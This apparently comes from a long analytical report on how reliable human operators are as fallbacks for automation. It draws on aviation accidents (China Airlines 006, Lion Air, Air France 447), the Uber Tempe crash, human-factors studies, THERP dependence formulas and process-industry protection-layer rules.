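A designer then adds automation that handles every easy case correctly and hands the 200 hard ones to the person. The person fails in 80 of them, because they still succeed in only 60% of hard cases. The designer expected two failures, based on the person's 99% overall success rate. Total failures fall only from 100 to 80, although the automation now handles 98% of the cases.

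The effect depends on how many of the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. If only half of the 200 handovers were hard cases, the person would succeed in about 80% of the 200. Some of the automation's limits have little to do with what people find hard. A car that hands over at the end of a motorway may give its driver an ordinary stretch of road, and the Uber software in Tempe failed to recognise a pedestrian, which people find easy. To predict how well a fallback operator will do, a designer needs the operator's record on the kinds of case the automation will hand over.

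Selection also makes real takeovers hard to interpret. A low success rate after takeovers doesn't prove that automation has made people worse, because they might have done just as badly if they had been in control all along. It is also unfair to compare a machine's record on the cases it keeps with the record of people who handle every case.

In the example, the hard cases were no harder than before. But Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. An automated system can also turn an easy case into a hard one.

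### China Airlines flight 006

In 1985, the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, hid the effects of a failing engine. The plane was cruising at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei for Los Angeles. The outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes what the flight recorder showed next.

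With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots learn to correct this mainly with the rudder, the vertical control surface on the tail. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it could only hold the right wing up with the control surfaces on the wings. To do this, it could turn the control wheel up to about 23 degrees to the left. The aircraft needed more and more of this correction because it was slowing down.

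| Time after the engine lost power | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds before | 7 degrees left | 2 degrees left |
| 28 seconds | About 20 degrees left | 3 degrees left |
| 61 seconds | 22.9 degrees left, the autopilot's limit | About 3 degrees left |
| 76 seconds | Still near the limit | Level |
| 111 seconds | About 22 degrees left | 23 degrees right |
| 128 seconds | About 20 degrees left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64 degrees right |

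For the first minute, the captain's instruments looked almost normal apart from the falling airspeed. The wings were nearly level and the heading had hardly changed. He could have recognized from the position of the control wheel that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control, but his hands weren't on the wheel and pilots don't normally check it when they scan their instruments. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, much as Bainbridge had warned two years earlier.

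The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed, apparently without realising how steeply the aircraft was banked. In the next 33 seconds the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet, rolled over and pointed almost 70 degrees down. The dive tore off parts of the tail. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and diverted to San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

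If he had taken over when the engine first failed to respond, his job would have been fairly routine. The airline's manual did not class the loss of one engine in cruise as an emergency, and he had practised engine failures many times in a simulator. Because he waited, he had to recover from extreme angles of bank and pitch, which the airline's simulator course did not cover. Major US airlines had similar courses.

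Masking explains only part of the accident. For about 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, the instrument for bank and pitch showed a growing roll to the right. It was next to the airspeed indicator, which he was watching. The NTSB blamed his poor monitoring and his preoccupation with the engine trouble, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also noted that the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both had continued safely to their destinations. The autopilot's behaviour therefore made the accident possible, but a crew could still have prevented it.

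### When the same conditions defeat both

During the dive, the 747 entered cloud. The captain could not tell which way the aircraft was banked, and he and the first officer thought their instruments had failed. The NTSB found that they had probably become disoriented and could not believe the instruments. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon.

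The cloud had not caused the autopilot's difficulty, so this was partly bad luck. In other cases, one condition causes trouble for both the machine and the person. Fog and low sun can blind a car's cameras and make it harder for the driver to see. A car that hands over control because its cameras can't detect the lane markings may hand it to a driver who can't see them either. On Air France 447, the ice that caused the autopilot to disconnect also left the pilots without reliable speed readings.

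How often automation hands back control in situations people handle badly depends on its design as well as the weather. Radar can work in fog, so a car that uses it may detect a vehicle that its driver can't see. Dirt on a sensor can stop a car from driving itself even when the driver can see clearly. For each reason for a handover, designers could check whether the person would have the information that the machine had lost.

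### The same failure after watching or controlling

Accidents like these can't show how much watching automation worsens people's performance, because the situations they inherit are also harder. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving the same failure to people who have been in control and people who have been watching. If the watchers respond more slowly or less well, psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

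*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested this with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, a program that can recommend or make decisions, and kept different amounts of control. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide for themselves.

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had relied more on the system took longer to decide. They also had lower situation awareness: they knew less about what was happening and what it implied. People who kept more control lost less of this awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss occurred most likely because people had stopped actively processing the information. Skill decay probably contributed little, since the experiment was far too short for people to get badly out of practice.

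This is good evidence that watching automation can slow people down, because harder cases can't explain the difference. But the harm Endsley and Kiris reported was slower decisions. A delay of a few seconds may not matter in a process that can be left alone for ten minutes, but in a car it may cause a crash.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation has been doing more of the work. They ranked the systems in each experiment by "degree of automation". A system ranked higher if it did more of a particular stage, or if it also took on a later stage. The four stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

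In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) use alarms to illustrate degrees of automation. An alarm that identifies a particular problem is more automated than one that signals only that something is wrong, and one that also recommends a response is more automated still.

For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each of several outcomes. A value of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means it did not consistently rise or fall.

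| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the person | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked but to make failures harder to handle. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

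The correlations show how consistent the trade-off was, but not how large. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results and treated statistically unreliable differences as ties. But size matters when deciding whether to automate. In the invented example, automation prevented 20 failures in easy cases. Automation would still reduce total failures if watching lowered the person's success rate on hard cases from 60% to 55%, but a drop to 50% would cancel the benefit, and a correlation of −0.34 is compatible with either drop.

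The trade-off looked much stronger in experiments that compared systems that only supplied information with systems that also recommended or chose actions, where the average correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and advised designers to keep people involved in those decisions if takeovers are a serious concern. The idea is plausible, but the correlation appears to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the same team. Other results were less clear. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), another of the 18 experiments, showed almost no relationship between degree of automation and performance after a failure.

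### The nuclear operators

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that this was a weak basis for advice about complex workplaces. Only one of the other four experiments had measured performance after a failure. It studied air traffic controllers and found no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear crews in a simulator of a full control room. The crews ran tests on the system that relieves pressure in the plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and at some point a valve failed to close. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews dealt with the valve or on their workload.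 Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the trade-off, because the valve had failed while the procedure system was still working. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to one. To test the trade-off, the procedure system itself would have had to stop working or give wrong advice. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

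They also had doubts about the measurements. In the situation awareness test, operators had to identify which readings were important at a given moment. An experienced operator could do that from general knowledge of the plant, without knowing whether a particular valve was open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

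Wickens and colleagues are right that this was not a full test of the lumberjack effect, but the experiment is still relevant to real accidents because automation often causes trouble without breaking down. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 worked as designed while an engine failed. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) treats automation that hides a component's failure as one type of "systemic" automation failure. Under that broader definition, a plant fault can be a fair test of automation, provided the automation conceals or mishandles it.

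The two sides also disagree about whether results from simple tasks apply to experts. Licensed operators know their plant and work as a crew, so they may regain an accurate understanding of the situation much faster than a student who learned the task that morning. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has confirmed some findings from novices by testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. But that work concerned common control-room tasks and doesn't show that the trade-off applies to experts. Tests in realistic simulators are also limited because the crews, like the volunteers in driving experiments, probably expect something to happen.

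Researchers also dispute whether degree of automation is a useful idea at all. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers can place real systems on a single scale. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that taught pilots a simple ladder of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in many ways, and the combinations don't form a ladder. Onnasch and colleagues accepted part of this point. Their method can rank two systems if one does everything the other does and more. It can't rank them if one analyses information more thoroughly but only the other recommends an action, and designers often have to choose between systems that differ in this way.

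The laboratory results are a good reason to test takeovers before giving a system more to do, but they aren't enough to predict how much worse a professional crew would perform. A better test would put professionals in a realistic simulator, make the automation fail or mislead them, and measure their performance before and after. Skraaning has described a series of experiments that partly fits this description. Operators work alone at a simulated small reactor, where automatic systems hide faults in the plant or work against each other.

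## How often do human fallbacks succeed?

Accident reports can't show how often human fallbacks succeed, because an accident happens only when every safeguard has failed, including the human one. Suppose one fault occurs 1,000 times and another occurs 20 times, and pilots fail to handle each one ten times, causing ten accidents. The two sets of accident reports may look very similar, even though pilots handled the first fault 99% of the time and the second only half the time. To calculate those rates, someone also has to count the flights on which the fault occurred and the aircraft landed safely.

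The same problem affects a common argument for replacing pilots. According to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, analyses of accident data find human error in up to 80% of accidents, and some people use this figure to justify giving humans a much smaller role. The figure leaves out the accidents that people prevent. If pilots contributed to 80 accidents and prevented 800, removing them would make flying more dangerous unless the automation could prevent most of those 800.

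Pilots also make mistakes on flights that end safely. NASA slides on cockpit monitoring cite a 2010 study by Key Dismukes and Ben Berman, who found between one and 19 departures from checklist and monitoring procedures per flight. So investigators who find several such lapses before a crash can't assume the lapses explain the crash. Lapses still matter. In observations of more than 14,000 flights at a major US airline, crews who monitored poorly or marginally mismanaged two to three times as many errors as those who monitored outstandingly.

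### The Lion Air crew that landed

On 28 October 2018, the day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew 182 passengers from Bali to Jakarta in the same aircraft, which had the same fault. A third pilot, a first officer qualified on the MAX, was in the cockpit's spare seat.

According to KNKT, the captain's control column began to shake just after take-off. He knew that engineers had recently replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which may be why he was quick to distrust his own instruments. He handed control to the first officer, whose display was working, and confirmed with the standby instrument that his own display was wrong. When he looked down to get the checklist, the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened three times, he decided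 it was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches.

By then they had been in the air for about eight minutes (calculated from the recorded times). A few minutes later he switched the trim motor back on, but the nose-down movements returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta, and the captain's control column shook for all 96 minutes of the flight.

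Accounts differ on how much the third pilot helped. In *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post, two unnamed people familiar with the investigation said that he had diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to stop it. According to KNKT's final report, the captain made the diagnosis, while the third pilot noticed the dive, raised the idea of turning back and later helped monitor the flight path and checklists. The final report is probably more reliable, although it depends partly on what the crew remembered.

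Fortune's *Lion Air Pilots Battled Confusing Malfunctions Before Deadly Crash* (2018) quotes Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who wanted to know why one crew could cope and the next could not. The first crew probably coped partly because it had a third pilot and partly because of how it divided the work, since a captain who isn't flying can pay more attention to an odd pattern in the trim. On the fatal flight, the captain was countering MCAS himself most of the time. The earlier flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, but it doesn't show that a normal crew of two usually would.

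Investigators have described three crews who faced a false MCAS activation on a passenger flight, and one of them landed the plane. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, calculated from this count, is about 1% to 91%. The crews also had different information and amounts of help.

The successful flight was poorly documented. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the shaking column, the runaway stabilizer or the cutout switches. After landing, someone moved the switches back to their normal position. Engineers worked on the symptoms he had reported and released the aircraft. He also filed a safety report describing the trim as "running to the wrong direction", but the airline's safety department didn't acknowledge it until about 8:30 the next morning, after the crash. When a crew copes with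 a dangerous fault, the people who could fix it may therefore not learn of it. If the aircraft hadn't crashed the next day, investigators might never have heard of the flight, and there may be similar successes that nobody has counted.

KNKT also published Boeing's records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the column shook to warn of a stall. Crews turned back on 21 of them, diverted on three and continued on five, and the other crew's decision is unknown. The records are limited evidence that pilots nearly always cope with a false stall warning, because they include the Lion Air flight that landed but not the one that crashed, although both had the same warning in the same aircraft. None of the other 29 flights was on a MAX, so their crews did not also have to deal with MCAS.

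### Other crews who lost their airspeed

After Air France 447, the BEA studied 13 other flights, from five airlines, on which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but all 13 crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits and later got the autopilot back. The aircraft's altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings.

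None of the 13 crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, including the steps pilots are supposed to memorise. No crew tried to set the recommended pitch of 5 degrees, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Two crews switched the autopilot back on when two of the speed readings agreed but were both wrong, which could have led the autopilot to make dangerous inputs.

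So the success rate is 13 out of 13 if success means keeping control, but zero out of 13 if it means doing what the manual required. The pilots seem to have kept control mainly by doing little except hold the aircraft's attitude or descend while they waited for the readings to come back. The longest continuous loss of readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. Crews can have an excellent record with a fault like this without understanding it, as long as they do little and the fault clears. Waiting would not have worked with MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until somebody stopped it.

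The BEA also compared reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Few had used the procedure. Some found it hard to choose a procedure with so many warnings, and others saw no point in one for doubtful airspeed when they were sure the readings were wrong. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening. The Air France copilots' long climb stands out in comparison with these crews' responses.

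These flights are not a random sample. The BEA included a flight among the 13 only if it had both the crew's report and the flight data, so a crash that killed the crew could not have qualified. This requirement also excluded a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the sidestick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees up, and they responded to repeated stall warnings by pushing forward hard enough to lift anyone who wasn't strapped in. Even so, the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude during the four minutes this lasted.

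The flights in these comparisons, together with Air France 447, include 29 successes and one crash, a success rate of about 97%. The true rate is probably higher, since crews who cope easily may not report the event, and the BEA knew of several other events that it lacked the data to study. But if a fault happens regularly, losing an aircraft in one of every 30 cases would be terrible.

### Faults on ordinary flights

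The evidence about everyday faults is better. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record the problems that arise and how the crew handles them. A working group of FAA and industry experts used observations from these audits in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) and concluded that pilots regularly manage malfunctions successfully.

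Observers recorded a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, but that figure doesn't measure how often pilots handle malfunctions successfully. Malfunctions featured in more than half of the major incidents that the working group reviewed, in which pilots had prevented an accident, but in only 15% of the accidents. If crews often failed to handle everyday malfunctions, malfunctions should be more common in accidents than on normal flights, and they aren't. As a rough illustration, if one flight in a million ended in an accident, there would be one accident involving a malfunction for every 1.3 million flights with a malfunction. The comparison is imprecise because the accidents may not be representative, and malfunctions this common must mostly be minor.

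The working group was more concerned about failures that no checklist covers, or that call for several checklists at once. Some of its interviewees thought these failures might be becoming more common as aircraft systems became more closely connected. Crews have handled some of them very well. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow, and the pilots kept the aircraft under control until it hit the ground with its wings level. But the working group chose its examples, including this one, to show what pilots can do, so they are as one-sided as a collection of accident reports.

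The working group also pointed out that people rarely record what pilots do to prevent problems. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, warned that the available data affect how people think about problems and solutions. An industry that records mainly errors will tend to look for ways to remove people. In a later paper, Holbrook proposed using the industry's large amount of existing data to study how operators keep flights safe.

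### Takeovers in test cars

Companies that test automated cars also record takeovers, but these records alone can't provide a success rate. The manufacturers' figures that Liang and colleagues cite cover how quickly test drivers took over, but not the hazards the drivers never noticed. A simple count of takeovers would also include those that came too late to help, such as the Uber operator's last-moment steering in Tempe.

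A useful success rate would require counting every situation in which the car was in danger of crashing, including those that ended well by luck. It would also require separating takeovers that prevented a crash from precautionary ones, which are probably much more common because companies want test drivers to be careful. Companies could simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, but the result would depend on their assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

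### Is human variability a strength?

People differ from one another, and the same person acts differently from day to day. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that this variability, which engineers often treat as a defect, is also an indispensable asset. System designers and procedure writers have to imagine the work in advance, but real conditions always differ somewhat from what they imagined, so workers adapt. For example, anaesthetic teams with a new patient monitor had to rearrange its display before each operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that eliminating such variability would make imperfect systems work less well, and that ignoring a procedure can sometimes be safer than following it.

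In the airspeed failures, thirteen crews departed from the procedure without harm, but two others pulled the nose up, and one of them crashed. Variability is more likely to help when people can see the effect of their actions and have time to change their minds. The anaesthetic teams could set up their display before the operation began, whereas the Air France pilots had to improvise with misleading instruments and very little time.

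Hollnagel and Dekker go too far when they write that nobody in a MAX cockpit could have imagined the work needed to save the aircraft. The captain who landed in Jakarta used an existing procedure. He also adapted by handing over control early, testing the trim motor again and giving the third pilot useful work. Hollnagel and Dekker give a good reason to count people's successes as well as their errors, but they don't estimate which are more common.

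### What an average leaves out

The success rate is easiest to estimate for familiar faults with clear symptoms and a checklist that fits. These happen on so many flights that observers can watch crews handle them, and crews almost always succeed. For a rarer but known fault, such as losing airspeed readings in cruise, investigators can make a rough estimate if airlines report the successes. Nobody can measure in advance the rate for an unforeseen failure, and even afterwards there may be only two or three cases, as with MCAS.

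An overall average can hide poor results in rare cases because familiar faults dominate it. The working group's data on unstable approaches, in which an aircraft isn't properly settled on its path or speed for landing, are a mild example. Pilots landed safely from 97% of these approaches. In the other 3% they abandoned the landing and climbed away, and 98% of those crews exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. That doesn't mean they nearly crashed, but pilots had much more trouble with this manoeuvre, which they seldom flew, than with landing.

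The gap could be far larger for unforeseen failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews face a million malfunctions, ten of which involve a failure nobody had predicted, and that they lose five aircraft, all in those ten cases. Their overall success rate is 99.9995%, but their success rate with the new failure is only 50%.

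## Was the human layer ever independent of the automation?

The simplest way to estimate the risk of a system with a human fallback is to multiply two failure rates. If the machine fails on one trip in 10,000 and people mishandle one problem in 100, the product is one accident in a million trips. But this is right only if people still mishandle just one problem in 100 when the machine has failed. The general rule is

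P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails, given that the machine failed)

The last term can be much larger than the person's ordinary failure rate, because whatever stopped the machine may affect the person too.

A 1980 draft of the NRC's handbook on human reliability shows how much a shared cause can raise the chance of repeated errors, even when only one person is involved. A technician has to calibrate three safety instruments. If he got each one wrong one time in 100, independently, he would get all three wrong once in a million times. But he uses the same test equipment for all three, and if he sets it up wrongly, every calibration will be wrong unless he notices. The analysts put the chance of a wrong set-up at one in 100. They judged that he would accept the first odd reading but would have a nine-in-ten chance of becoming suspicious at the second. That leaves a one-in-1,000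 chance of three wrong calibrations, a thousand times higher than if the errors were independent.

### Putting numbers on dependence

The handbook sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which analysts use to estimate how often operators will make mistakes. THERP has five levels of dependence between one task and the next, ranging from zero, where failing the first task has no effect on the second, to complete, where failing the first task guarantees failing the second.

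The handbook illustrates the levels with a person checking their own tax return. If they add up a column of figures again in the same order, they will probably repeat any mistake, so the dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, but a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If they redo the work the next day without looking at the first attempt, the arithmetic is practically independent. But an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably mislead them both times, so for that kind of error the dependence stays high or complete.

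Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the formulas for all five levels have the same form. If N is the chance of failing the second task by itself, then

P(second failure, given the first) = N + a(1 − N)

where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The table applies this to the machine that fails once in 10,000 trips and the person who fails one time in 100.

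| Dependence | Chance that the person fails, given that the machine failed | Accidents per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N = 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 = 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 = 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 = 50.5% | 50.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

High dependence therefore makes an accident about fifty times as likely as simple multiplication suggests.

The formulas are only an illustration here, because THERP models dependence between human actions, not between a machine and a person. For equipment, a 1983 NRC guide to the method told analysts to account separately for the chance that a signal the operator needs never appears. A newer NRC model represents how one failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This is closer to a takeover, but the first failure in the model is still human.

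The numbers are rough even for human actions. The handbook called them interim values, and its authors chose them partly because they gave believable answers. They had dropped an earlier scheme, which put low dependence a quarter of the way from N to certainty, because the jump from zero to low dependence was too big. Yang and Park note that analysts have used the values unchanged for over four decades.

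Yang and Park have started estimating dependence from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's "low" level of 5%. But each estimate relied on only one or two cases in 12 to 16 attempts where a student failed both actions, and they had to assume a value for N. All eight pairs also had at least one such double failure, so the estimates probably overstate how dependent such actions usually are.

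Despite these weaknesses, the formulas help show what is worth improving. Suppose better training reduces N from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Accidents fall by 90% if the person is independent of the machine, but by less than 1%, from 50.5 per million trips to 50.05, if dependence is high. With high dependence, almost all the remaining risk comes from how the machine's failure affects the person, so a company would have to reduce that effect instead of improving its operators' general skill.

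### Four ways automation affects its own backup

When automation works well for a long time, people can become less attentive. Only the Tempe crash clearly shows this, since both airline crews were alert and trying to control their aircraft when they crashed.

Inattention need not make the operator's failures statistically dependent on the car's. An operator who looks away a third of the time, whether or not the car is about to fail, will miss roughly a third of brief hazards in either case. The mistake is to plan with a failure rate measured in attentive people. If a company instead measured the rate among operators who had been supervising a reliable car for months, it could multiply that rate by the car's failure rate without much error, at least as far as attention is concerned.

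**Information.** The automation supplies much of the information a person needs to notice and understand a failure. In the handbook's tax example, a firm that prepares a return from a client's records can't detect a false but believable expense, so for that error it depends completely on the client.

All three cases show this effect. Uber's software delayed its alert, the 737 MAX's bad sensor also set off false warnings, and the ice on Air France 447 took away the crew's speed readings as well as the autopilot. The NTSB compared the two aircraft types because the alerts in both failed to lead crews to the right procedure. It explained that in closely connected systems, one fault can set off a separate alert in each system it reaches. After Air France 447, the BEA had recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such a fault. The recommendation was closed by February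 2019 with a response classed as "partially adequate".

People usually have some information that the failed equipment does not control. The Tempe operator could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. The first officers on both MAX flights had working instruments, and the Air France pilots could still see the aircraft's pitch. These sources made recovery possible, but the crews had to work out which instruments to trust.

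Designers decide much of what operators can learn about a system, so a designer's wrong assumption can weaken both the automation and its human backup. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabilizer, and used that assumption to justify both relying on one sensor and not telling pilots about MCAS. When the assumption proved wrong, the crew had to deal with a fragile system that Boeing had not described to them.

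Air France 447 shows a milder version. Because Airbus relied on the aircraft's protections, pilots were least prepared for a fault that removed those protections. The Tempe crash doesn't clearly show this effect, because Uber had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

The automation's behaviour also determines how long the person has to act. In Tempe, someone who relied on the software's alert had almost no time left. On the 737 MAX, if the pilots did not fully undo one MCAS push, the next was more dangerous. On Air France 447, the automatic trim made the stall harder to escape, but the crew had at least a minute to act, so lack of time was a smaller part of their problem.

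### When can a person count as an independent safeguard?

Chemical and oil companies face the same question when they rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. Many use layer of protection analysis, which starts with how often something goes wrong and reduces that frequency for each safeguard. Because this means multiplying failure rates, the method has strict rules about independence.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) restates the industry guidelines' conditions for counting an operator's response as an independent protection layer (IPL). No single failure may disable both the operator's response and another safeguard. This applies to everything the response needs, including the sensor and its pipework. An operator whose own error started the problem can't count as a safeguard against it, because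 the cause of that error, such as tiredness or bad instructions, may still be present.

In one of their examples, operators watch the levels in the tanks that supply a plant and switch to another tank before one runs low. A low-level alarm that uses the same level reading doesn't count as a safeguard against failing to switch in time, because the reading is part of the cause. An alarm from a separate transmitter can count if operators have more than an hour to respond, a written guide and yearly practice.

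Bridges and colleagues recommend allowing more than five minutes for problems operators can deal with from the control room, and more than ten for problems that require them to go out into the plant. The company also has to train everyone who might be on duty, including stand-ins, and collect and audit evidence, usually from drills, that they can respond in time.

Without further calculation, engineers can assume an operator failure rate no lower than one in ten, and only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, clear instructions and feedback that the response is working, and doesn't need other people to carry it out. If any of these conditions isn't met, they need a more detailed estimate or data from the site. The one-in-100 rate in the earlier example was a tenth of this default.

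HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies similar rules. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes a complete safeguard as "detect – think – do" and notes that companies often consider only whether the operator will detect the hazard. HSE would not accept an operator as an independent layer if they relied on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or had other demands on their time. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that alarms used in such functions need more administration and documentation than ordinary ones.

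The table applies the main conditions to the three cases.

| Condition | Tempe | 737 MAX | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate warning | No, but the operator could watch the road | No, one sensor caused both the fault and the false warnings | Partly: the disconnection alarm worked, but the stall warning relied on speeds from the blocked tubes |
| Enough time | A few seconds | Several minutes in all, but only seconds between MCAS pushes | One to two minutes |
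| Ability to carry out the response | Yes | Not always: the Ethiopian first officer could not turn the trim wheel | Yes |
| Training for this failure | Yes, with dummy jaywalkers | None before the first crash; instructions but no simulator practice before the second | Only at low altitude and without the fault messages |
| Testing of the response | Little: Uber rarely checked how operators behaved on the road | Only without the sensor fault's other effects | None at high altitude after an unexpected failure |

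None of these operators would have qualified as an independent safeguard, but the reasons differ. The Tempe operator had suitable training and a clear view of the road, but Uber had little evidence that she was watching it and had also given her a tablet to use. The MAX crews did worst on this checklist. Bridges and colleagues include a check that the operator is strong enough to move a valve by hand, and the Ethiopian crew had similar difficulty moving the trim wheel.

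The time limits are meant for operators who have to diagnose a fault in a slow process, so it would be unfair to apply them directly to cars and aircraft. An attentive driver can brake for a pedestrian almost at once, yet no driver could count as a safeguard under a five-minute standard. The other conditions don't depend on how fast the process is, though, and testing people's responses seems even more important when they have no time to correct a mistake.

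Adding a second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In its 1983 guide, the NRC assumed that extra people in a control room would add little, because they would tend to follow the shift supervisor's thinking. In the Marshall oil spill, the supervisors accepted the operators' wrong diagnosis. Chambers describes a different solution at British fuel depots, which had relied on operators both to fill the tanks and to catch overfilling. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot, the depots added an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer.

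### Does a dependent fallback still help?

A person can be far from independent of the machine and still prevent many accidents. In a million trips, the machine in the example fails 100 times. Even at high dependence, the person prevents about half of the accidents those failures would cause. That leaves about 50 accidents, far more than the one the company expected but fewer than the 100 that would happen with no fallback.

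The real dependence may also be much weaker than that. Nearly all the crews in the airspeed comparisons kept control, although the fault took away information they needed. How well a person works as a backup depends largely on how the machine fails. The Tempe operator had taken over promptly when the car alerted her earlier in the trip, but she was a poor backup for a failure that came without an alert.

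This defence of human fallbacks works only if the person supplements the other safeguards. Suppose a company accepts a machine that fails twice as often because a person will be there to catch the failures. At high dependence, it will have 101 accidents per million trips, one more than with the better machine and nobody watching.

Uber and Boeing both relied on a human backup where they would otherwise have had to build a more robust machine. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on its operator instead. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy, because Uber had not fully replaced what Volvo's system could do. Boeing used a single sensor and counted on pilots as the backup.

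The formulas also leave out accidents that a person helps to cause by intervening wrongly, as the pilot flying Air France 447 did, and unnecessary shutdowns that a person prevents. Bridges and colleagues point out that an operator can recognise a false alarm and keep a plant running when an automatic trip might shut it down. A company has to weigh both effects, as well as the accidents the person prevents, to decide whether a fallback is worth having.

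### Who takes the blame?

After an accident, people may blame the operator for a failure that the automation made more likely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having had only limited control over what happened. She argues that control is now spread among designers, managers, software and operators, while ideas about responsibility still focus on the individual nearest the accident.

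The main examples in Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones" are the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and many accounts then blamed the accident on operator error.

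The Tempe case fits Elish's description best. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, although Uber's decisions had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous. In the other two cases, prosecutors charged Boeing, Air France and Airbus. That is only weak evidence against Elish's argument, because the pilots had died and could not be prosecuted.

The NTSB named the Tempe operator's inattention first in its probable cause, but this is not a legal finding of fault. The agency's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so it can name an operator's mistake without deciding how much punishment the operator deserves. US law also bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

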